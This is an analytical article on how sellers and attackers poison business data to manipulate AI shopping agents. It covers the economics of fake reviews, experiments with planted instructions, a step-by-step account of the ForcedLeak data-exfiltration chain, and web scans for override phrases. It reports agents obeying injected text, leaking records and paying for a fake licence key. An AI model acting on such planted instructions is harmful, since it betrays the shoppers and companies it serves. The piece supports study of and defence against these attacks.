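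If a planted review has a one in a thousand chance of fooling each agent that reads it, and 10,000 agents read it, the expected number of victims is ten. This average is the same whether or not fooling one agent makes the review more likely to fool others. But if the shoppers all use the same model and make similar requests, the number of victims could vary widely between reviews. Most might fool nobody, while an occasional one fools thousands.

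## Does it pay a seller to poison data?

The seller of the Fell kettle is deciding whether to plant something that will lead agents to buy it. The expected profit from planting is:

$$m\,\Delta q - c - pF$$

Here $m$ is the profit on each kettle, $\Delta q$ is the number of extra kettles sold, $c$ is the cost of planting, $p$ is the chance of a penalty and $F$ is its size. Planting pays if the result is positive. The seller can estimate $m$ and $c$ fairly well, but $\Delta q$ depends on which models shoppers use and on what rival sellers do.

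The best evidence on what real sellers gain comes from fake reviews, which sellers were buying long before shoppers had AI agents.

### Who buys fake reviews, and when

*AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026) describes how sellers buy fake reviews on Amazon. A seller recruits customers in a private social media group. Each customer buys the product, posts a five-star review and gets a full refund, sometimes with an extra payment.

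Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, estimated how fake Amazon reviews affect sellers and shoppers. They used data on about 1,500 products whose sellers had asked for fake reviews on Facebook, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*. These sellers raised their prices and still sold 27.2% more units on average. Honest sellers sold 4.4% fewer units and cut their prices to compete.

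Some invented figures for the Fell show why this is tempting. Suppose each kettle sells for $38 and costs $20 to make, sell and deliver, for a profit of $18. A fake review costs the seller about $20, because the reviewer keeps the kettle and gets the $38 back, so twenty reviews cost $400. If the Fell normally sells 20 kettles a week, a 27.2% rise in sales adds about $98 a week in profit, which covers the cost of the reviews in a little over four weeks.

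Few of the sellers in the Facebook groups were well-known brands. Their products were typically several months old and already had good ratings, but sales had been falling just before the seller started recruiting reviewers. When the sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for newer products. This suggests many of the products were worse than their ratings had indicated. The refund also makes buying reviews more expensive for higher-priced products, and Zhai and Ching cite an estimate that most sellers who buy fake reviews charge about $15 to $40 for their products.

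AI may have made fake reviews more valuable. Since August 2023, Amazon has shown an AI-written summary above the reviews, which summarises reviewers' opinions on the themes they mention most often. Paid reviewers tend to praise the same general merits, while genuine customers write about varied experiences, so fake reviews influence the summary more than the average rating.

Zhai and Ching found that after the summaries appeared, the sales ranks of products likely to have fake reviews improved by around 20%. The ranks of products sold by Amazon itself, which almost never buys reviews, fell by around 10%. The two groups differ in other ways that could explain part of the difference. But the summaries were not unusually positive for expensive products in the suspect group, which suggests that fake reviews biased the summaries of the cheaper ones.

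### What a better listing is worth

A seller could also try to win over agents honestly. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured the gain from doing so with ACES, a mock store where an agent picks one of eight products. They tested eight product categories, from staplers to washing machines, with three models as buyers.

In each category, the researchers recorded 200 choices by the buying agent and picked one product whose description they would try to improve. They gave a second AI model the store page, the product's features and every product's share of the agent's purchases, and asked it to rewrite the description to appeal to the agent. They told it not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. They then reran the 200 trials with the new description.

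The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But in 75% of cases, the new description made no statistically significant difference. In the rest, the gains were large, such as 21.8 points for a mousepad with GPT-4.1 and 23.6 points for a phone cover with Gemini.

A seller who rewrites a listing will probably gain nothing, but trying costs very little and carries almost no legal risk if the text is true. Planting false content has to bring in enough extra profit to be a better choice than a truthful rewrite, which is harder than being a better choice than doing nothing.

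A fake rating might do this. In another experiment, Allouah and colleagues randomly changed prices, ratings, review counts and positions, then fitted a model that gives each product a score. Under this model, adding $x$ to a product's score multiplies its odds of selection by $e^{x}$. For GPT-4.1, each extra star adds 8.3 to the score, so a tenth of a star multiplies the odds by $e^{0.83}$, about 2.3. If the agent chose a product 10% of the time, an extra tenth of a star would raise that to 20.3%. The same increase in rating would raise it to 15.4% with Claude and 16.0% with Gemini.

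Suppose the Fell has 100 ratings that average 4.3, and the store displays a simple average. Seventeen fake five-star reviews would lift it to 4.4 and, on the earlier figures, cost $340. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the seller could instead use the higher rating to raise the price by about 67% and sell as many kettles as before. These estimates come from a store where the agent chose from a single page and had no budget limit.

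In each ACES test, only one of the eight sellers rewrote its description. If all eight did, they could not all gain, because their shares of the agent's purchases always add up to 100%.

### When rivals do the same

*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2025) argues that manipulation can trap sellers in a prisoner's dilemma, where each seller does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had cheated. The table gives invented weekly profits for two kettle makers.

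| | Fell plants nothing | Fell plants text |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn plants nothing | Tarn $100, Fell $100 | Tarn $30, Fell $150 |
| Tarn plants text | Tarn $150, Fell $30 | Tarn $70, Fell $70 |

Planting raises Tarn Home's profit from $100 to $150 if the Fell's seller is honest, and from $30 to $70 if the Fell's seller also plants. The Fell's seller faces the same choice, so both plant and earn $70 each, instead of the $100 each would earn if both were honest.

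A high enough penalty would end the dilemma. If the expected penalty for planting were more than $50 a week, neither seller would gain from it. Between $40 and $50, a seller would gain by planting if the rival were honest, but not if the rival were already planting, so one seller would probably plant and the other would stay honest.

Nestaas and colleagues tested planted instructions on commercial AI search engines in 2024. They put invented products on their own website and added instructions to some of the pages. In one test, Bing Copilot recommended the invented cameras 34.0% of the time without the planted text and 59.4% of the time with it. The planted text made it recommend them about as often as real cameras from established brands, which it recommended 57.9% of the time in both cases.

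The dilemma experiment used four competing books and varied how many of the four product pages contained planted instructions. The table shows how many percentage points a seller's recommendation rate changed when that seller joined those already planting instructions.

| Sellers already planting | Bing Copilot | Perplexity's default model | Mistral Large | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | +18 | −5 |
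| One | +32 | +26 | +29 | +17 |
| Two | +28 | +41 | +28 | −7 |
| Three | −16 | −5 | −32 | −99 |

The first seller gained little on most systems, though it could benefit if its rivals lost recommendations. The second gained on every system. The fourth always lost, and it lost nearly everything with Claude because Claude often refused to recommend any book when it detected several attacks.

Nestaas and colleagues conclude that an honest seller always has a reason to start planting, because planting raises its recommendation rate relative to its competitors'. But once the other three sellers are planting, a seller that cares only about its own sales has no reason to join them. The results therefore support the warning that everyone loses if everyone plants, but they don't form a strict prisoner's dilemma, which would require the last honest seller to gain by planting too.

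The requests named the researchers' website, which real shoppers would not do. Microsoft also added protections to Bing after hearing about the attacks, so the exact gains are probably out of date. But Claude's refusals were an early example of a problem for attackers that newer models have made worse.

### When a planted order backfires

Paeng (2026), in *The Injection Paradox*, gave models 40 Korean-language documents about wireless earbuds and asked them to rank the products. Four documents covered the Edifier NeoBuds Pro 3, a competitive product from a little-known brand. Paeng altered one of the four and counted how often the models put the Edifier in their top two.

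One version added an order disguised as metadata, the background information attached to a document. Another contained only persuasive material: an emotional story, references to the latest products of 2026 and an unfounded claim to be number one. A third combined the order with the persuasive material, added a sensational opening and was about three times as long.

| Model | Original documents | Persuasion only | Order only | Everything combined |
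|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 24% | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 37% | 12% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 70% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 66% | 8% | 0% |

The order more than doubled the Edifier's rate on GPT-4o-mini and cut it by 46 percentage points on Opus. Opus did more than ignore the altered document. When Paeng replaced that document with a review of an unrelated brand, Opus still put the Edifier in its top two 28% of the time. With the combined version, it never did, although the other three Edifier documents were unchanged.

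The model ranked other products higher, but it never refused to answer or said that it had excluded the brand. The effect also didn't spread to the whole collection. When Paeng attacked an Apple document instead, the Edifier's rate on Opus fell from 54% to 46%, which could easily be chance. Paeng suggests that the model lowers its trust in the brand, but the model may only be reacting to words associated with the brand.

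For a seller, the result turns the choice of attack into a bet on which models shoppers use. Let $s$ be the share of shoppers whose agents run GPT-4o-mini, and suppose the rest use Opus 4.6. The order gains 23 points with the first group and loses 46 with the second, so it pays only if:

$$23s > 46(1-s) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad 69s > 46 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Even if planting poisoned data were free and went unpunished, it would pay only if more than two-thirds of shoppers used the vulnerable model. If the cost and expected penalty together were worth five percentage points, the threshold would rise to $51/69$, or about 74%.

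The threshold depends on the two models. In a version with the order and a longer document, GPT-5.4 went from 24% to 82%, while Opus 4.6 fell from 54% to 14%. The seller would gain 58 points among shoppers using GPT-5.4 and lose 40 among those using Opus 4.6, so planting would pay if at least 41% of shoppers used GPT-5.4. A seller rarely knows these shares, and a model update could turn a profitable order into one that hurts the seller.

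Persuasive text that contains no order is safer for the seller. It raised the Edifier's rate on all four models, so it would not backfire on any mix of them, although the increases on GPT-4o-mini and Opus were small enough to be due to chance. If the pattern holds for other products, training models to penalise planted orders will push sensible sellers towards false or slanted claims.

The experiment has several limits. Paeng ran 100 trials per version for GPT-4o-mini and Haiku but only 50 for Sonnet and Opus, and tested one type of product in the main comparison. A combined attack on Apple and Samsung earbuds also lowered their rates on Opus, but the 14-point fall for Samsung could have been chance. Every document went straight into the model's context, while a real search might not have retrieved the altered one. The calculation also counts a place in the top two as a sale, so the threshold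 could differ for an agent that buys only its first choice.

### Planting text in a rival's material

If an order can lower a brand's ranking, a seller can use one against a competitor. The Fell's seller could post a review of the Tarn that orders AI assistants to recommend the Tarn. A model like Opus might then avoid the Tarn, and anyone investigating would suspect Tarn Home.

The same calculation applies in reverse to this sabotage. The planted order changes the Tarn's rate by $23s - 46(1-s)$, which is negative whenever $s$ is below two-thirds. So if too few shoppers use the vulnerable model for the Fell's seller to profit from planting an order in its own listing, planting one in the Tarn's reviews would hurt the Tarn. Paeng describes this only as a technical possibility and didn't test reviews on a shop's product page.

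But a seller that hurts a rival doesn't necessarily gain its customers. The best-known brands (AirPods, Samsung's Galaxy Buds and Sony's earbuds) took 87 of the 100 places in the top two in Paeng's 50 combined-attack trials on Opus. A small competitor that had paid for the sabotage would have got very little for its money.

The same problem may explain why fake negative reviews of rivals are rare on Amazon. Zhai and Ching attribute this to the high price of fake reviews and the large number of sellers, because a saboteur pays the whole cost but shares the customers a rival loses with every other competitor. Sabotage makes more sense in a market with two or three serious rivals. Agents could also make it cheaper, since a few invented stories about danger were enough to change most recommendations in the travel experiment by Zendel and colleagues.

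An attacker can also plant the text outside both products' pages. Nestaas and colleagues put instructions on one news page to promote a different, invented newspaper and suppress its competitors. On Bing, this worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for instructions on the promoted page itself. But in 80% of the successful attacks, the answer never mentioned the page with the instructions, so the newspaper's owner could plausibly deny involvement.

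This makes penalties harder to design. If a store automatically punishes whichever product a planted instruction promotes, a rival can trigger the penalty on purpose. The store would need evidence of who wrote the text.

### What GEO services charge

A seller can also pay someone else to influence AI answers, and much of the published evidence on this trade comes from China. Caixin Global reports that vendors charge roughly 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) a quarter, or 20,000 to 30,000 yuan a month, to shape what investors see about listed companies. Vendors guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask about a company's earnings will see the client's preferred version, and some also plant damaging information about competitors.

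At $7,000 a quarter, the Fell's seller would need about 390 extra sales to break even. That is 30 a week, when the kettle normally sells only 20. The service would make more sense for a product with a higher profit margin.

The buyers described in the Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) fit this pattern. Many are small or new brands that can't afford large advertising campaigns. Makers of health products, physiotherapy devices and cosmetics are also keen, because their margins are high and their industries have few settled standards. The newspaper found that the trade continued after a television exposé in March 2026, and that the publicity made more people aware of it.

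The newspaper also describes how vendors try to show clients that a campaign worked. They ask an AI system about a type of product before the campaign, when the client's brand is missing from the answer, and again afterwards, when it appears. This isn't evidence of extra sales. Answers also vary between attempts, so a vendor could get the desired result by asking several times.

Cruder tools may cost much less. *AI投毒产业链揭秘* (楼下便利店, 2026), a post on the Chinese portal Sina, puts the price of software that mass-produces false articles at 39.9 yuan, under $6. A social media post is weak evidence for what such tools can do, but anyone with a language model can produce many articles cheaply. Getting AI systems to retrieve them is harder.

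An AI recommendation can benefit a seller beyond the purchases that agents make. KrASIA's *GEO or gimmick?* reports that noodle shops in Shanghai put up signs saying that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI system, had recommended them. Demand also rises around big sales, and Liu (2025), in *Brands Compete for Visibility in AI Chatbots*, describes brands paying for GEO during China's Double 11 shopping festival.

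### Fines and closed accounts

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has banned the sale and purchase of fake consumer reviews since October 2024. UCLA Anderson Review puts the maximum penalty at almost $52,000 per violation. The Fell's twenty reviews would bring in about $580 after costs if the extra sales lasted ten weeks, so even a 1.1% chance of one maximum fine would wipe out the expected profit. A seller who thought the chance was lower, or who was beyond the FTC's reach, would still expect to profit.

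European penalties depend more on company size. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans fake reviews and lets the competition regulator fine businesses up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. EU law prohibits traders from posting or commissioning false reviews. When several countries jointly pursue a widespread infringement, member states must set a maximum fine of at least 4% of the trader's turnover in the affected countries.

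These review rules fit some kinds of poisoning better than others. A paid review that invents a danger is plainly a fake review. But if a seller puts instructions to AI assistants in its own product description, a regulator would probably have to rely on broader laws against misleading or unfair business practices, because the description isn't a review.

Chinese regulators have already fined GEO companies. IT之家's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026) reports that a small Shenzhen firm studied what AI models tend to cite, invented industry ratings and posted them on several social platforms. The local market regulator treated this as false advertising and fined the firm 50,000 yuan. In June 2026, a Beijing regulator fined another firm the same amount for inventing figures about itself, including a 49% market share.

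Each fine equals one client's quarterly fee at the prices Caixin Global reports. A firm with ten such clients could treat the fine as a modest business expense, unless the publicity also drove customers away.

Academics differ on how well Chinese law covers the practice. Zhao Binghao, a professor quoted by Caixin Global, considers the definition of GEO abuse, the liability for it and the penalties unsettled. *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (陈 and 朱, 2026), by two competition law specialists at Nankai University, argues that existing laws already cover invented rankings, ratings and expert reviews. A regulator can punish these as false advertising without proving that an AI system cited them or that a customer believed them.

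A regulator needs stronger evidence to accuse a firm of disrupting the AI system itself. For such cases, 陈 and 朱 recommend repeated tests over time and records of what the firm posted, because a single bad answer proves very little. They also find it hard to classify campaigns whose statements are each more or less true but are selected in a misleading way.

They would usually hold the client mainly responsible if it ordered the false claims or knowingly allowed them. The GEO firm could also be liable, and couldn't excuse itself by saying it only provided a technical service. China also has voluntary GEO standards covering pricing, contracts and manipulation, according to *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026).

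A store can act without going to court. Amazon can delete planted reviews, which removes their benefit, or close the seller's account, which ends the seller's sales on the site. Losing an account is a serious threat to an established brand, but much less serious to a seller who can open another. This may partly explain why well-known brands were scarce in the Facebook groups.

### What the platform gains

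A store earns money from the sales that fake reviews produce, so it has a reason to tolerate some of them, but it also needs shoppers to trust its ratings. In the model by Gandhi and colleagues, quietly finding and deleting fake reviews costs Amazon more revenue in the short run than any other policy they considered. Amazon loses the extra sales, and shoppers who don't know about the deletions trust the ratings no more than before.

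UCLA Anderson Review reports that, in the model, the platform would profit most by convincing the public that enforcement is strict while blocking only enough fake reviews to make this believable. This result describes an incentive and isn't evidence that Amazon follows such a policy. Gandhi and colleagues also conclude that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform, so a company that plans far enough ahead has a reason to remove them.

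Shopping agents could change these incentives. In ACES, a "Sponsored" label made all three models less likely to choose a product in a given position. Amazon's "Overall Pick" badge had the opposite effect, raising the rate at which Gemini chose a product from 10% to 42.6%. If agents discount advertisements but trust the store's own endorsements, the store has more reason to keep those endorsements reliable, but it could also sell them for more.

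## What has happened outside the laboratory?

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no publicly confirmed cases of a customer or company losing money or private information because a customer-facing agent read poisoned business data. This absence needs explaining, because sellers have reasons to attempt such attacks and hundreds of millions of people use shopping assistants.

There is much better evidence that attacks through poisoned data are possible, and that people attempt them, than that they have succeeded outside research. Researchers have successfully attacked products already on sale. They have also found prompts planted on real websites, including some that try to make an agent pay for something. These findings don't establish that criminals have exploited the product flaws or that agents have obeyed the planted prompts.

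### ForcedLeak

The clearest demonstration involving a company's own customer records is ForcedLeak. The security company Noma Security found this flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents, and reported it on 28 July 2025. It affected organisations that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns a form on a company's website into a record of a possible customer, called a lead. Accounts in The Hacker News and Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* describe the attack, which worked like this:

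1. The attacker fills in the public form and writes instructions to an AI agent in the Description field.
2. Salesforce's software stores the form, including those instructions, as customer data.
3. An employee later asks the agent an ordinary question about incoming leads.
4. The agent reads the stored record and follows the attacker's instructions as well as the employee's. It searches the customer database for sensitive information about leads.
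5. The agent sends the information to a domain the attacker controls, in a request for an image.

An image can leak data because software loads the image by sending a request to a web address, and the data can be added to that address. Salesforce limited which outside sites could receive such requests, but its list of approved sites included a domain whose registration had expired. Anyone could have bought that domain for as little as $5.

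An employee set off the leak, so ForcedLeak was not strictly a failure of a customer-facing agent. But the attacker needed only the write access that any visitor to the website has. A support bot that read the same record while helping a customer would encounter the planted text too.

The flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 on a standard severity scale, which measures how much damage a flaw could do, not whether anyone has exploited it. The Hacker News mentions no actual theft, and the trade site Salesforce Ben says only that organisations using the feature might have been affected.

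Salesforce took back the expired domain and released patches that stop its agents from sending output to addresses outside a trusted list. The programmer Simon Willison, who writes about prompt injection, calls ForcedLeak a classic case of the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent can see private data, reads untrusted text and can send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, and Willison thinks the last is generally the easiest to remove.

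Salesforce's patches blocked that route for leaking data, but they didn't make the model better at recognising instructions in a customer's record. An attacker who wanted the agent to change a record rather than leak one might not need an outside address. The patches also left old records in place, which is presumably why The Hacker News relays advice to search existing leads for suspicious instructions.

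Itay Ravia, head of the research group Aim Labs, told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak, a flaw his group had earlier found in Microsoft's software that could leak data without the victim clicking on anything. He expects more such flaws in popular agents that retrieve stored documents.

### Flaws in retailers' assistants

Attacks on a store's own assistant would be closer to the kettle purchase, but the two best-known reports don't show that the attacks relied on planted business data.

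In 2024, the security company Tenable got Amazon's Rufus to suggest Pepsi as a healthier alternative to Coca-Cola. Tenable's *Amazon Rufus AI* warns that someone could do the same through reviews or product descriptions. Tenable didn't plant any, because doing so could have harmed real shoppers and would have broken Amazon's user agreement. Its examples, which also include Rufus revealing its system prompt, seem to come from researchers typing into the chat. This is direct prompt injection, which affects only the person typing.

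Tenable reported the problem on 20 August 2024. Amazon replied that it had already found the problem, but the company had not fixed it when Tenable published. Amazon has since changed the assistant's name and much of what it does, so the test is weak evidence of how Alexa for Shopping would respond today.

A newer case is even harder to classify. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026) covers Rein Security's research on a major retailer's assistant. The article's summary describes a chain of weaknesses that could let attackers bypass security controls. It doesn't mention planted listings or reviews, so the case shouldn't be counted as poisoned data.

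Tenable's restraint points to a general gap in the evidence. A researcher who posts a poisoned review on Amazon can't control whose agent reads it, so responsible tests use a mock store or the researcher's own website, as Zendel and colleagues did when they tried their invented travel reviews on commercial browser agents. Such tests can show that a commercial agent is vulnerable, but not whether the planted text would get past a real marketplace's checks.

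### The Apollo-9 wristband

In March 2026, the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) ran a test on the open web for its annual 15 March programme exposing companies that mistreat consumers. An industry insider working with CCTV reporters invented a smart wristband called the Apollo-9, which supposedly had quantum-entanglement sensors and could measure blood sugar without piercing the skin.

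According to the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, the insider used the Liqing GEO Optimization System, a program sold openly on a Chinese shopping site, to produce articles with false specifications, reviews by invented customers and endorsements from invented experts. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, reports that two mainstream AI models began recommending the Apollo-9 to people who asked about smart wearable devices within hours of the insider publishing more than a dozen articles. The China Media Project adds that several platforms were recommending it three days later.

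The test worked through false statements. Neither account describes any instructions to the chatbots in the articles, although the China Media Project says the wider trade embeds hidden ones. The Apollo-9 articles had to get into the search results without help, unlike the planted pages in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, and they did so for a general question that didn't name the product.

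The test was still a television demonstration, not a measurement. Neither account gives the number of questions the reporters asked or how often the chatbots failed to mention the wristband. Nobody could have bought an Apollo-9, so the test had no victims.

The companies' replies left some doubt about whether their chatbots were affected. ByteDance said its chatbot, Doubao, was unaffected by such systems. Alibaba said the technique did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model, but a model can reason well and still repeat a false article that its search returned.

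The programme also contained evidence of real campaigns. One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in the past year and guaranteed a place in an AI system's top three recommendations. The founder of a GEO company, identified only as Li, said that clients wanted to use AI poisoning themselves but hoped their rivals would not. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Nestaas and colleagues describe. Vendors have a reason to exaggerate their results, but less reason to invent clients who want to cheat.

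China had no specific rules on GEO at the time. Its national market regulator had recently promised more work on digital advertising, including AI-generated content, and the vice-president of a trade association called for an official list of trusted sources. In June, a Beijing regulator fined a GEO firm for inventing figures about itself. The China Media Project notes that the broadcast was part of a wider official campaign about the dangers of AI, in which officials also warned of "hostile forces" and pro-Western bias. The government therefore had political reasons to publicise the test, but that isn't evidence that the chatbots' answers were fake.

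### Companies that plant instructions

Ordinary companies have also been caught sending instructions to other people's AI assistants. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that it had reviewed 60 days of links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 containing prompts meant to plant a company's promotional message in an assistant's memory. The links came from 31 companies in fields such as finance, health and legal services, including one that sold security products.

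The companies typically hid the prompt behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking the button opens an assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this instruction, it may favour the company weeks later in a conversation about something else. A free software package called CiteMET lets websites add such buttons easily.

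The text travels in a link and arrives as the user's own message, so this isn't poisoned business data in the usual sense. Microsoft says planted memories could also come from documents or web pages, but the trend it observed involved links. It doesn't report that any recommendation or purchase changed, and its example of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical. The prompts worked better on some assistants than on others, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several earlier results on its own assistant, Copilot.

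Planted memories could still make poisoned reviews more effective. Microsoft points out that many of the websites also have comments or forums, and that once an assistant trusts a site, it may extend that trust to what strangers post there. For example, an assistant that remembers a kettle shop as an authority might give more weight to a fake review on the shop's website.

A more aggressive case became public in December 2026. A developer was using an AI agent with Alibaba Cloud, which rents out computing services. After about an hour of normal use, ordinary queries began to fail, and some returned a long block of text addressed to the agent. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the text included requests for the computer's login name, its internet address, the location of the project's code and the agent's own instructions.

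Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the text. It described this as a measure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop sending countermeasures in the form of prompts. The developer provided none of the information, and there is no sign that any other user's agent did.

The developer checked that the connection had a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain, so the text apparently came from the company and not from an intruder. The incident didn't involve shop data, but a shopping agent depends on merchants' servers in much the same way. If it follows instructions from any server it can identify, it would have no protection against a merchant that behaves like this.

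### Scans of the web

Four research teams have looked for planted prompts on a larger scale. The April 2026 study by Khodayari and colleagues gives the most detailed counts. Google published a similar scan the same month. Two security companies published the other reports, *Fooling AI Agents* from Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* from Zscaler.

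| Research team | Where it looked | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion addresses from the public archive Common Crawl, plus results from two services that scan the internet | 15,387 planted prompts on 11,722 pages |
| Google | Several monthly Common Crawl snapshots, each of 2 to 3 billion pages | A 32% rise in malicious prompts from November 2025 to February 2026 |
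| Unit 42 | Web data gathered by its own security systems | Twelve cases, a scam advertisement and the most common aims |
| Zscaler | Malicious websites its researchers had come across | Two campaigns, tried on 26 models |

Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as requests to ignore previous instructions, and found 31,206 matches. Reviewers removed about half of these because they were harmless, for example when the page was a tutorial about prompt injection.

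Planted prompts are still rare on the open web, although Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes it as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents. The best basis for an estimate is the Common Crawl data, in which Khodayari and colleagues found planted prompts on 9,676 pages, or about one address in 124,000. Of the pages with an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already had a planted prompt then.

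Most of the prompts were unrelated to selling. Some prompts appear more than once in the table because one prompt can have several aims. A host is roughly one website.

| Apparent aim | Prompts | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting an AI system, for instance by making it output random numbers | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing visitors that are AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
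| Overriding instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Many site owners seem to have been trying to keep AI companies from copying their pages. Google's scan similarly found pranks, attempts to drive bots away and a page meant to trap them with endless text. It also found businesses promoting themselves, including with a long prompt that an automated marketing tool seemed to have written. The few attempts at data theft were crude, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

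For business data, it matters more who wrote the prompts. In Common Crawl, site operators planted 80.6% of them on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material that outsiders supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings, and 1.8% were in comments and similar posts. The Fell's seller would belong to one of these two smaller groups, whether it poisoned its own listing or a review of the Tarn. Khodayari and colleagues don't say how many of the prompts were in marketplace listings, but they found higher rates on shopping sites, even among some of the most popular ones.

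The prompts aimed at support agents were few but potentially serious. These agents were the main targets of the 13 attempts at data theft and of 157 prompts containing commands, such as one to delete a database table. An agent with access to customers' orders could do much more damage by obeying such a command than a program that only summarises web pages.

### Pages that ask an agent to pay

In four of its twelve cases, Unit 42 found pages with instructions for an agent to take out a paid subscription, make a donation, buy running shoes or send $5,000 through PayPal. Another page, for a spa, included instructions for AI systems to write only positive reviews.

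Unit 42 also describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement, most of them hidden from human readers. They apparently targeted the software that checks advertisements before a platform shows them. Such an attack could help a false offer reach shoppers even if their own agents never read the hidden text, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of one getting past an ad checker in real use.

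The most common aim in Unit 42's data was to produce irrelevant output, at 28.6%, followed by destroying data at 14.2% and getting past content checks at 9.5%. Unit 42's sample contains more serious attacks than the Common Crawl sample, possibly because a security company's systems look for malicious sites. As Khodayari and colleagues point out, neither Unit 42 nor Google estimated how common planted prompts are on the web as a whole.

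Zscaler's main example is a website posing as software documentation. Text hidden from human readers tells the agent that it can fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, by card or cryptocurrency. The visible page offers people the same useless key. Zscaler traced related sites through ten public code repositories on GitHub. One of the sites, which sells running shoes, is the site Unit 42 described in March, so adding the two companies' cases together would count it twice. The repositories also suggest that one attacker was behind several of the sites.

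### Could the planted prompts have worked?

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the planted prompts by asking 13 models to summarize the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four formats. The models followed the planted prompt in 81 of 5,200 runs, or about 1.6%. Small models did so in 4.2% of runs and commercial models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, in 0.6%.

Models followed 3.9% of planted instructions when given just the page's words, but only 1.1% when given its full code, which reveals that some of the text is invisible to human readers. Software that strips a page down to save space may therefore make planted text more convincing. Part of the difference arose because long pages overwhelmed some models, which then produced no usable answer. In six runs, a model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway.

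These tests covered only reading and gave the model no tools to misuse. Zscaler gave its test agent a browser and a means of payment, and 4 of 26 models paid for the fake licence key: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler calls this "measurable real-world impact", but the agent ran in a closed test environment with no real money. It also had no spending limit and could choose when to use its tools. A ChatGPT Wallet user would have seen the $3 charge and could have refused it, though a developer who wanted the software to work might well have approved it.

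The site's cryptocurrency account had received payments, but Zscaler suspects that they came from the attacker's earlier schemes rather than from victims of this one, because the amounts were larger than the price of the key.

The second campaign used a fake website for DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings. The page contained hidden instructions for AI systems to treat it as the official site. When Zscaler also supplied the real DeBank site, none of the 26 models classified the fake one as legitimate. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when given other sources that did not include the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given no other sources. Like Claude in that test, a shopping agent that reads only a merchant's own page has no other source to check it against.

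None of this shows how many planted prompts have worked on real users' agents. The 1.6% is a share of test runs, not of real visits, and many of the prompts ask for something harmless, such as a story. But the commercial models' low rate suggests most of the prompts now on the web would usually fail against a good model.

### Why incidents may go unseen

StakeBench and Kankaala's test showed that some attacks leave the victim nothing to notice. A shopper who receives a mediocre kettle will probably blame the product rather than the agent. Even if the shopper suspects the agent, the loss is so small that an investigation would cost more than the refund.

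Proof is also hard to obtain. If a false story about a scalded child leads an agent to buy the Fell, the payment is genuine and the seller delivers what it promised. To show that the story caused the purchase, an investigator would have to rerun the request many times without the story, using the same version of the model and keeping the other reviews unchanged. A company that found such a case might prefer to refund the customer quietly.

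Attacks that break something are easier to spot. The developer who exposed Alibaba Cloud was looking into queries that had stopped working. If the service had answered them correctly and added its request for information at the end, the developer might never have read the response.

The web scans can also miss planted text. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and pages that require a login, which would include support tickets and customer records. A dishonest site can also show its planted text only to AI agents and send an archive's software a clean page. Even text that a scan finds may later disappear. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited pages in January 2026, about a third of the prompts they had found in the visible part of a page's code were gone.

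The largest gap is that the scans look for crude instruction injection, which current models resist best, and provide almost no evidence about forged records and false claims. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of their prompts tried to override the AI system's task, but they had searched for phrases that do that. A forged rating, a false stock notice or an invented danger contains no such phrase. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound.

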